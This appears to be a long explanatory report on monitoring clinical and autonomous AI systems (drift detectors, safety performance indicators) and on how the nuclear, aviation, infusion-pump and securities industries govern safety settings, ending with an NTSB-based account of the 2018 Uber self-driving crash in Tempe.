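Control charts need true outcomes, but a successful alarm can prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose 100 alarms include 20 for patients who would have become septic, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 10 of them. The records will show 10 correct alarms and 90 false ones. More effective treatment therefore makes the alarm look less accurate, and retraining the model on these records would treat the 10 saved patients as if they had never been at risk.

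Monitoring only untreated patients doesn't solve this. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) explains that these patients mostly had low risk scores and that clinicians' trust in the model changes over time, so a monitor that ignores treatment may raise too many false alarms. The paper develops a CUSUM chart whose control limits adjust as data arrive, and uses simulations to examine how over-trust in a model can delay detection of a decline in its performance.

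Accuracy figures can't measure how much good the alarm does either. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that the number of correct alarms is different from the number of bad outcomes the alarms would prevent. Even when an alarm can sound only once, at a fixed time, the first number is only an upper limit on the second. A hospital could measure the effect by silencing some alarms at random, but that would be hard to justify for sepsis.

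### Do drift detectors warn in time?

Because outcomes arrive late, many teams use automatic drift detectors to monitor inputs and scores. These detectors can raise alarms when nothing has changed, miss real changes in small samples, or flag changes that don't matter.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 inputs and no drift. The population stability index, popular in industry, sorts each input's values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the reference data. At its customary threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so the threshold is useless at that size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of each input,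 raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days on average.

Singh then gradually added up to 20 years to people's ages over ten days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the largest shift on 90% of the days, first detecting it after two days. It detected a five-year shift on only 30% of days. A third detector, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never gave a false alarm but missed every shift. The study used one data set. Singh concludes that a standard correction for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but this is doubtful because the detailed results list identical counts with and without it. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one false alarm on about half of all days, so the software had probably applied a correction already.

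Statistical tests of inputs do not measure how well the model performs, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the consequence with chest X-ray models. They altered the models' internal representation of the images in a direction that the final layer ignores, which left all 18 outputs unchanged. A detector monitoring the internal representation raised an alarm in all six trials, while one monitoring the outputs raised none. When they changed the images instead, with blur, noise and other alterations, the first detector responded in 97% of conditions and the second in 52%.

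Output-based signals better predicted how much the probabilities would worsen, but an internal signal better predicted loss of the ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The two main models did not meet the study's quality threshold. Two others met a lower threshold and gave the same result on the harmless alterations, so that result is probably not due to weak models.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test, with 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after it. The model's average ranking accuracy hardly changed during the first wave, but a combined check on images and outputs detected the change in the data after a delay. In a separate test with more male patients, the check found nothing in samples of 500 images but detected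 a 40% increase in samples of 4,000. A large provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, so drift detection is another reason for deployers to pool data.

Confidence scores do somewhat better on small samples, but not reliably. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight monitors on three data sets where the model's accuracy was known to have dropped. One standard method trains several copies of a model and uses their combined uncertainty. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, it flagged the drop 13% of the time with 10 cases and 64% with 50. The significance level was 10%, so 13% is barely better than chance.

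D3M samples many variants of the model's last layer and measures how often each disagrees with the deployed model. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is unusually high compared with earlier data. In its developers' tests with 50 cases, D3M caught 69% of the drops in accuracy in the heart data, 74% in a set of everyday photographs and 99% in tissue slides, but its results on the heart data varied widely between runs. It raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where accuracy had barely changed. Input tests can raise many alarms in such cases.

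The worst case for a deployer is a model that deteriorates without triggering any detector. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated such a case in a mental-health setting. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without true outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that used true outcomes detected the fall soon after it began if outcomes were available immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

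A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check outcomes, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system is working well. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay experts to label new cases. Given the simulated failure, a deployer should also label a sample on a fixed schedule.

### Indicators that can disprove a claim

A dashboard can show dozens of numbers without anyone knowing which of them should stop the system. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) requires each indicator to test a particular claim in the safety case. Smooth cornering is an indicator only if the safety case relies on it. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is also not an indicator, because whether 1% is acceptable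 depends on the other sensors.

If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to fix the system or the argument. The San Diego team's minimum sensitivity would meet this definition only if a safety case contained the claim it tests.

The threshold still has to allow for chance. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that is exactly on budget has a 39% chance of at least one incident in 50 million kilometres, so one incident doesn't show that the fleet is over budget. Three or more would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time. Data from an individual car can't show whether the rate is over budget, so the indicator has to use fleet data.

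*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. UL 4600 distinguishes *lagging* indicators, such as crashes, from *leading* ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, and does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also requires developers to record which version of the system produced the data, which helps with the problem of miles driven on old software.

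*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) goes beyond a true-or-false test and uses measurements to revise the estimated risk. Its example is an aircraft that taxis itself. In either approach, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case, usually the company whose product is under review.

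### When an indicator becomes a target

People judged by a number tend to improve it by whatever means are easiest. A manager who must keep unnecessary pump stops below ten a month can raise the cut-off, which lowers the count but lets patients come closer to an overdose. A company can reclassify a crash as not its fault. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, warn that an adversary may game a set of monitoring metrics. Adding metrics is an imperfect remedy because, as they also note, watching many at once produces more false alarms and misses and can overwhelm engineers.

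Pairing indicators that move in opposite directions when a setting changes helps more. Raising the pump's cut-off reduces unnecessary stops but increases the number of times the flow comes near the safety limit, so a reviewer who sees both counts will notice the trade-off. UL 4600 recommends comparing the predictions of leading indicators with the later results from lagging ones. If the leading indicators improve year after year but injuries don't fall, those indicators have stopped measuring safety.

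Ratiu and colleagues turn this comparison into indicators of how well the monitoring itself works. One trips when a serious loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator. Another trips when the same threshold is crossed again before engineers have finished analysing the previous breach, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. They present these as a starting point and have not yet tested them on a real fleet.

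All of these defences depend on an honest count of harms. The company being judged should therefore not decide alone which events to count, and someone outside it should be able to see the raw records, including the events the company excluded.

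## How older safety-critical industries fix their settings

Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, hospitals and stockbrokers had to decide who may choose or change a dangerous setting long before they used machine learning. US nuclear power has the most complete written rules. Every reactor licence includes *technical specifications*, which list values and conditions the operator must respect. The operator can't change these specifications without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

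### From safety limit to surveillance test

The company applying for a licence proposes the specifications. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the company to derive them from its safety analysis, which examines the accidents the plant might suffer, and to summarise its reasons for everything except the administrative rules. The NRC can add items, and it makes the specifications part of the licence. The reasons, known as the "bases", are not part of the specifications, but the NRC's training text *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* tells readers always to check them before reaching a conclusion, partly because they may define what counts as working equipment.

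The specifications link each limit to the equipment that protects it and to the tests of that equipment:

| Item | What it fixes | What the operator does if it is breached |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A bound on a process variable, such as pressure, that protects a barrier against radioactive release | Shuts the reactor down, notifies the NRC, finds the cause, and restarts only when the NRC authorises it |
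| Protective setting | The value at which an automatic device acts, early enough to keep the variable within the safety limit | If the device does not work as required, takes appropriate action, which may include shutdown, and reviews the cause |
| Condition for operation | The lowest performance of equipment that safe operation requires | Shuts down, or follows a remedy that the specifications allow |
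| Surveillance test | The tests, calibrations and inspections that show the rest still holds | Normally treats the equipment as not meeting its condition for operation |
| Administrative controls | Staffing, procedures, records, audits and reports | Depends on the provision |

The specifications also list design features, such as materials and geometry, that would significantly affect safety if someone altered them.

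The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) bases the safety limit for pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit on engineering codes. The circuit is designed for 2,500 pounds per square inch. During a disturbance, one code allows the pressure in the vessel to rise 10% above that, and another allows the pressure in the pipes to rise 20%. The limit follows the stricter code, which gives 2,750, or 2,735 on a gauge that reads zero at atmospheric pressure. Before any fuel goes in, the components must also pass a water-pressure test at 125% of the design pressure, which is higher than the safety limit.

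Safety valves and an automatic shutdown on high pressure keep the circuit within this limit. To size the valves, engineers assume that the plant suddenly loses all demand for its power and that the reactor doesn't shut down directly in response. They also don't count on six other systems that might help, including the power-operated relief valves and the spray that lowers pressure. A hospital that counted on ordinary nursing care as a full backstop for a sepsis alarm would be making the kind of assumption these engineers avoid.

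The right response to a breach depends on the state of the plant. If the pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, the operator has an hour to correct it and shut down. If the reactor is already shut down, the operator has only five minutes to correct it, because the vessel may be cooler and cooler steel stretches less before it breaks.

Conditions for operation also come with deadlines. If one of two emergency pumps fails, the specifications might allow three days for repairs before the operator has to start shutting down. If no listed remedy fits the situation, a default rule gives a running plant one hour to prepare and 37 hours in total to reach cold shutdown. The deadlines also apply when staff disable equipment on purpose, for example to test it, so a plant can't keep running indefinitely with a listed safeguard switched off. The NRC warns operators against disabling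 equipment for convenience, and against disabling two redundant systems together if there is an alternative.

As with the drug pump, shutting down is not always the safest response. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant that reprocesses used fuel need not shut down a process if stopping it would further reduce the margin of safety.

### Deciding what belongs on the list

A reactor has far more adjustable values than a licence could usefully list. Since 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule has required a limiting condition for operation for anything that meets at least one of four criteria.

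- **Warning of a failing barrier:** instruments that detect significant deterioration of the boundary holding the coolant and show it in the control room. One example is a monitor on the drains that collect leaking water.
- **Starting assumptions:** a variable, design feature or restriction that an accident analysis takes as its initial condition, such as the water level in the pool that condenses escaping steam.
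- **Main line of defence:** equipment that the accident analysis relies on to limit the damage, such as emergency cooling.
- **Demonstrated importance:** equipment that operating experience or *probabilistic risk assessment* has shown to matter for public safety. Such an assessment estimates risk by combining the probabilities of many possible failures. The manual's example is the instrumentation that acts when the control rods fail to shut the reactor down.

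The criterion about starting assumptions is the easiest to overlook because the values it covers may do nothing to stop an accident. They matter because the analysis is valid only if they are true when the accident starts. If an analysis of the sepsis alarm assumed that nurses open every chart at least once every two hours, that assumption would belong on the list, even though it is not a software setting.

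The NRC adopted the criteria because the list had grown too long. It explained in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, that the original 1968 rule had lacked clear criteria for what to include. From 1969 onwards, the specifications came to include essentially all of the NRC's requirements for operating a reactor. Applications to amend licences rose several-fold, and operators and NRC staff had less attention for the requirements that mattered most. The NRC judged that this had "an adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

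Overlong specifications can also directly cause disturbances in the plant. When equipment listed in them fails, the operator must take the required action, which may mean reducing power or shutting down. If the equipment matters little, that action may carry more risk than the fault. The NRC expected shorter specifications to reduce these disturbances, among other benefits.

Agreeing on what to remove took a long time. In 1982, the NRC proposed dividing the specifications into two groups. Any change to the first group would need prior approval, but few changes to the second would. The NRC deferred the plan, partly because the dividing line was hard to define. In 1985, NRC staff and an industry group proposed criteria for drawing the line in separate studies. The NRC published three of the present criteria in 1987, added the one about demonstrated importance in 1993, and put all four into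 the regulation in 1995. Using them to shorten existing specifications was voluntary.

Items that meet none of the criteria can move to documents that the operator controls. According to the NRC manual, many plants list these items in a separate manual with the same format as the technical specifications. Fire suppression systems, for example, moved from the specifications to other administrative controls.

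The NRC received only three letters about its proposal to put the criteria into the regulation, but they raised objections from both sides. One commenter argued that shorter specifications would be harder to enforce and would weaken operators' attention to safety. The commenter also argued that they would reduce public participation, because the public can take part in the review of each licence amendment, and that a safety impact that nobody could quantify might not exist. In the Federal Register, the NRC replied that it could still inspect plants and enforce the rules for documents outside the specifications, and that removing an item would itself require an amendment open to public participation.

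That reply addresses only part of the objection about participation, because the public can contest the removal of an item, but the operator can often change the item afterward without any public process. The remark about quantification is also fair, since the NRC offered no measurement of the harm. It relied on more than two decades of experience and on the agreement of the industry, which also stood to save money. Still, a long list plausibly draws attention away from its most important entries, much as frequent false alarms from a low threshold distract hospital staff from the real ones.

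The industry objected to the criterion of demonstrated importance. Its representative argued that the criterion went beyond what adequate protection of the public requires, and one commenter called the reference to operating experience subjective and wanted it deleted. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had also asked for more guidance on what "significant to public health and safety" meant. The NRC kept the criterion because not every risk model captures everything that operators have learned. Without it, the list would depend entirely on analysts anticipating the right accidents.

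### What Part 53 changes

In 2026 the NRC added another route to a licence, Part 53, meant to suit a wider range of reactor designs. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as optional and gives its effective date as 29 April 2026.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* replaces the four criteria with a classification. Each item of equipment the plant's analysis classes as "safety-related" needs a condition for operation and surveillance tests. The specifications must also limit the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and set operating limits that protect its safety functions. These limits don't assume a particular arrangement of barriers, whereas the older criteria refer to a "reactor coolant pressure boundary", which some new designs may not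 have in the usual form.

Part 53 also creates a second tier for equipment that is "safety-significant" without being safety-related. The operator manages this tier through its own control measures, which must identify who has authority to change a configuration. Every part of the plant's organisation affected by a change must be formally notified and must approve it. This arrangement resembles the two-tier system that the NRC deferred in 1982.

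The classification now determines how strictly the rules treat each item, so an operator might be tempted to reclassify equipment. According to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile, Part 53 guards against this by allowing a change without an amendment only if no equipment loses its safety-related status and the change causes no more than a minimal decrease in *defence in depth*, the practice of having several layers of protection.

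These rules may change. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that an executive order directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and that the NRC issued Part 53 during that revision. This section describes the older rules as they stood in July 2026.

### Working out a protective setting

Suppose a safety analysis shows that pressure will stay within the safety limit as long as automatic shutdown begins by the time pressure reaches 1,000 units. The analysis already allows for the rise in pressure while the shutdown takes effect. The remaining question is how far below 1,000 to set the device that triggers the shutdown, since its readings are not exact.

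Say the device has two sources of error, one of up to 6 units and one of up to 8. If they are independent, they will rarely both be at their worst in the same direction, so engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(6² + 8²) = √100 = 10

The setting can therefore be at most 990, before any further margin. If the errors are not independent, for example because heat affects both, this formula understates the risk. Adding the errors directly gives 14 and a maximum setting of 986. Engineers also add any known bias directly. If the device always reads 3 units too low, the 990 becomes 987.

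The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an industry standard under which the "up to" figure for each random error must be a "95/95" bound, meaning 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of errors. With fewer measurements, the bound has to be wider, so the operator must accept a wider margin. If 100 test readings have a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3.6 units, standard statistical tables give a multiplier of about 2.23 and a bound of about 8. With only ten readings and the same standard deviation, the multiplier is about 3.38 and the bound is about 12. The combined error then rises from 10 to about 13.6, and the maximum setting falls to about 986.

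An earlier draft, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), notes that about half of the errors outside the bound make the device act too early, which is safe. Under this standard, the chance that measurement error makes it act beyond 1,000 is therefore at most about 2.5%. Equipment failures and software errors add to this risk. If the full margin would cause too many unnecessary shutdowns, the draft recommends better instruments or more frequent calibration, and strongly discourages narrowing the margin.

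The maximum setting also depends on the interval between calibrations. Suppose the error of 6 units is the drift that can build up over six months, and the operator wants to calibrate every 24 months to save money. If drift continues in one direction, it can reach 24 units over the four periods. Combining this with the other error gives a total of about 25, so the maximum setting is about 975. If the drift in each period is independent, the four periods combine to only 12 units, and the maximum setting is about 986. The draft calls for the first method, though the NRC guide of 2021 notes that NRC staff and outside parties had long discussed which was right. Under either method, approval of a 990 setting based on six months of drift does not cover a 24-month interval.

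Technicians then test whether the device is behaving as the calculation assumed. Suppose they leave it set at 985, expect it to drift by no more than 6 units, and find it acting at 977 at the next test. Although 977 is further from the danger, the NRC draft still treats the change as a reason to investigate, because unexpected drift in either direction suggests a faulty instrument or a faulty calculation. A hospital could apply the same rule to an AI alarm. If measured sensitivity jumped from 80% to 95% with no change to the system, staff should find out why before treating it as an improvement, since the hospital may only have changed how it records sepsis.

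The draft advises engineers to overestimate the error when choosing the protective setting but to underestimate it when deciding how much drift to tolerate. A high estimate gives the protective setting a safer margin, but using the same estimate for the drift limit would make the test less sensitive and hide malfunctions.

The NRC guide reports that inadequate allowances for error led to operational problems at plants and may have let some run outside their permitted conditions. When operators began formal reviews, they found that settings in the calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations. An AI deployer can make the same mistake if the safety case justifies one threshold and the configuration file contains another.

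### Changes an operator may make alone

Outside the technical specifications, the operator can make many changes without prior approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* defines "change" broadly, covering equipment, procedures, and the evaluations that show the plant will work as intended. Procedures include the staff actions and response times assumed in the safety analysis.

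A change needs a licence amendment if it alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight tests. Four tests ask whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in one of the following:

- the frequency of an accident that the safety report has already evaluated
- the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- the consequences of such an accident
- the consequences of such a malfunction

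Two more tests cover changes that could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. Another applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material. The last applies if the operator departs from the evaluation method in its safety report. Without that test, an operator whose change failed under the approved method could look for a more lenient one.

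The operator must write down why each change it makes without NRC approval needed no licence amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The system's weakness is that the operator is the first to judge its own change, and the rule doesn't define "more than a minimal increase" with a number. The NRC might not see the summary for two years. But the written reasoning gives an inspector something specific to dispute, and most AI deployers now produce less than that when they change a threshold.

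The NRC can also approve a method for calculating settings, as part of a "setpoint control program", rather than approve each number or leave the choice to the operator. The operator can then revise the settings under that method without an amendment. In its draft, the NRC asks for methods explicit enough that several analysts working independently would reach the same answer. This approach could suit AI systems that developers often retrain, since each new version may need a new threshold. A hospital's safety committee, for example, could approve the calibration data, the limit on misses and the formula, and the technical team would then recalculate the threshold after each retraining.

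### Aircraft software, infusion pumps and stock trading

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats some settings as part of the software. It calls such a setting a *parameter data item*, meaning data, such as a configuration table, that influences how the software behaves without changing the executable code. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, published the standard in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as a way of showing that software meets its airworthiness rules.

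A developer must verify this data as rigorously as the software that uses it. The developer checks that each value is correct and consistent with the others, that the file contains nothing unexpected, and that the tests have covered every element. The developer can verify the data separately from the program only under certain conditions. For example, the requirements must define the data's structure and permitted values, and tests must show that the program behaves properly across that range. Otherwise the developer must test them together. Airlines can change some software themselves, but only where the approved design allows it and protects the rest of the software from their changes.

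Under this approach, nobody could dismiss a new alarm threshold as "only a configuration change". But verification checks a value against the requirements, and the requirements may be wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

Hospitals have more freedom to set the limits on infusion pumps. Many modern pumps contain a drug library, a table of dose limits for each medicine. The manufacturer supplies the pump and the software, and each hospital fills in the limits, usually through a group of pharmacists, nurses and doctors. A *soft limit* triggers a warning that the nurse can override, and a *hard limit* blocks the dose. For one drug, a hospital might put the soft limit at 20 units an hour and the hard limit at 40 on an adult ward, with much lower values on a children's ward, so a manufacturer could not choose one pair of limits for both.

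Local control works only if staff use the limits. In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (2005), Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues alternated periods with the pumps' dose warnings on and off for heart-surgery patients, and found no measurable fall in serious medication errors. Nurses had often bypassed the drug library, and the researchers thought this partly explained the result. The trial tested early pumps in one hospital, so later designs may do better. But it shows why a review of the dose limits should also check whether a nurse can start an infusion without them.

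US securities regulation gives brokers control of the checks on their customers' orders and forbids them to hand that control to most other parties. A broker that is a member of a stock exchange can let customers send orders through its connection, and some brokers used to let those orders through without checking them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. The broker's systems must now reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, that exceed limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

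The rule leaves the numbers for these limits to the broker. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise a limit. The only exception is that a broker can assign certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, but it can't assign the financial limits. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

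The customer may profit from a looser limit, while the broker and the rest of the market could bear much of the loss if an algorithm goes wrong. The broker also has a conflict of interest, because it earns more commission on larger orders. Exclusive control therefore settles who is responsible for a bad limit but doesn't ensure that the limit is good.

| Industry | Who proposes the value | Who approves it | Who can change it in use |
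|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Operator | NRC | Operator, under an approved method or outside the technical specifications if none of the eight tests applies |
| Aircraft software | Developer | Aviation authority, as part of the approved design | Developer after verifying it again; airline where the design allows |
| Infusion pumps | Hospital staff | Hospital | Hospital; nurses can override soft limits |
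| Stock trading | Broker | Broker, with annual certification by its chief executive | Broker only |

The differences partly reflect who has the relevant knowledge. A hospital knows its patients better than a pump maker does, and a broker knows how much a customer can afford to lose. They also reflect who would suffer from a mistake. People living near a reactor have no say in its operation and could all be harmed at once, which is a strong reason for a public body to approve its settings. An AI system might need more than one of these arrangements. For example, a developer could set a limit that no deployer can loosen, and let each deployer choose a stricter value for its own site.

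### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Nuclear limits are based on physical models that connect a variable to a harm. Engineers can calculate the stress a given pressure puts on a steel vessel, test the vessel above that pressure, and expect the same relation to hold next year if they account for ageing. Most AI systems have no such model. A score of 5% from the sepsis network has no fixed relation to whether a patient dies. The outcome depends on how the laboratory reports its results, how common sepsis is on the ward, and what the nurse does next. When sepsis became half as common in the earlier example, patients with the same score had half the risk.

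There is also no clear equivalent of the safety limit. The cooling circuit should hold below 2,735 pounds per square inch, and shutting down automatically at a lower pressure mainly reduces electricity output, though any unnecessary shutdown also causes a disturbance. An alarm threshold has no comparable safe side, because moving it in either direction harms someone. An approver can limit the rate of misses, but misses within that limit will still harm some people.

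The formula for combining errors is also harder to justify for AI models. It assumes that errors are independent and roughly normal, which engineers can check by testing the instruments. Two AI models trained on similar data may fail on the same cases, as the guard and the model it monitored did in the earlier example, in which case the formula would give too small a margin.

Surveillance tests are weaker for similar reasons. A technician can feed a known pressure into a gauge and see whether the device acts at the right point. A hospital can run stored cases through its alarm to check whether someone has changed the software or the threshold, but this won't show whether today's patients still resemble the stored ones. The NRC draft notes that a setting stored as a digital number does not drift. An alarm threshold doesn't drift either, but the meaning of the score that the software compares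 with it can still change.

Engineers can derive limits for some AI systems much as they would for a reactor, because those systems control physical quantities such as the flow of a drug pump or the gap between two cars. Nuclear regulation also uses statistics where physics alone is not enough. One of the fuel limits in the NRC specifications for Westinghouse plants requires at least a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel rod avoids a dangerous loss of cooling. But the physical process behind that limit does not depend on who the plant's customers are, whereas a medical model's accuracy can change with its patients.

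Much of the nuclear system doesn't depend on physics. An AI deployer could give a written reason for every critical value, limit how long a system can run with a safeguard switched off, and investigate unexpected changes in either direction. It could also record why each change it made alone didn't need outside approval. These practices can't supply the right threshold, but they would make a badly chosen one easier to find and correct.

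AI systems also change too often, and have too many settings, for a regulator to review every value. The NRC struggled with the volume of amendments from roughly a hundred reactors, whose designs change slowly. A developer may update an AI model every few weeks and supply it to thousands of organisations, each with its own settings. A regulator could instead approve the methods for choosing these values and review individual numbers only where a single error could do great harm.

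## Accident and recall investigations into settings that led to harm

While nuclear operators have to justify a setting before they use it, accident investigators work back from the harm to the settings that allowed it, often using recordings that nobody outside the company would otherwise have seen.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. It published its reconstruction of the crash in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle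 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | Lidar (laser ranging) detected her |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Car kept its speed |
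| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary, then moving along the next lane | Car kept its speed |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Pause ended, alert sounded, software planned a gradual slowdown |
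| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator turned the wheel, which switched the system off |

The sensors worked and first detected the pedestrian about 107 metres away. The problem was how the software predicted her path. It used an object's class and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It therefore never identified that she was walking into the car's path.

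The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

### One second of waiting

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. When the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a step called "action suppression". During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms making the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. The delay involves the same trade-off as the sepsis alarm's score.

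After the pause, the car followed a second rule. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because it was not set to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Rough estimates from the recorded speeds show how much these values mattered. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under Uber's chosen braking cap of 7 m/s², it needed about 27 metres to stop, so the software treated the crash as unavoidable. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres at full force. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but slowly. The safe-distance formula for following another car is similarly sensitive to how hard the car will brake.

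The jerk limit also mattered, so fixing only the one-second pause, the most conspicuous fault, would have left most of the danger. If Uber had removed both the pause and the rule against braking for a crash the car could not prevent, but had kept the jerk limit at 5 m/s³, the braking would still have built up too slowly. By the same rough calculation, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

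The operator got no alert when the pause began, and the only alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert a second earlier might not have saved the woman, because the operator looked up about one second before impact and the NTSB concluded that the operator could not avoid the collision by then. A useful alert would have needed an earlier trigger, such as the software repeatedly reclassifying an object on the road ahead.

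### The factory brakes

The Volvo had left the factory with forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to make the switch-off automatic.

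Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have acted 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat favourable, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated range for pedestrians ended at 43 mph, about the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

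Uber did not violate any federal safety standard by switching off the car's ordinary collision-avoidance system, because no standard required cars to have one. The NTSB found that switching it off mattered because Uber had not replaced all of its functions. In some respects, Uber's experimental system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

### Who chose the values, and what Uber changed

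Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different settings.

| Setting | In March 2018 | Reason | After December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause before emergency braking | 1 second | Fewer violent manoeuvres for false alarms | None |
| Braking when a crash is unavoidable | Gradual slowdown | Operator expected to act | Hardest allowed braking |
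| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | Limited role for the software in emergencies | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off | Radar interference, conflicting commands | On |
| Earlier positions of a reclassified object | Discarded | None reported | Kept |
| Staff in the car | One | More cars on the road, simpler note-taking | Two |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | None reported | 25 mph |

Uber had a real technical reason for switching off Volvo's system, but the problem could be fixed. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. It could probably have done this before the crash if anyone had made it a condition for testing.

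Uber alone proposed, approved and changed the settings for the pause, the braking rule and the switched-off safeguard. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without a background in safety. No official had reviewed the settings, because Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing.

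All of those choices relied on an attentive operator. In nuclear terms, her attention was a starting assumption of the safety analysis and should have had a surveillance test. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber filmed her, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

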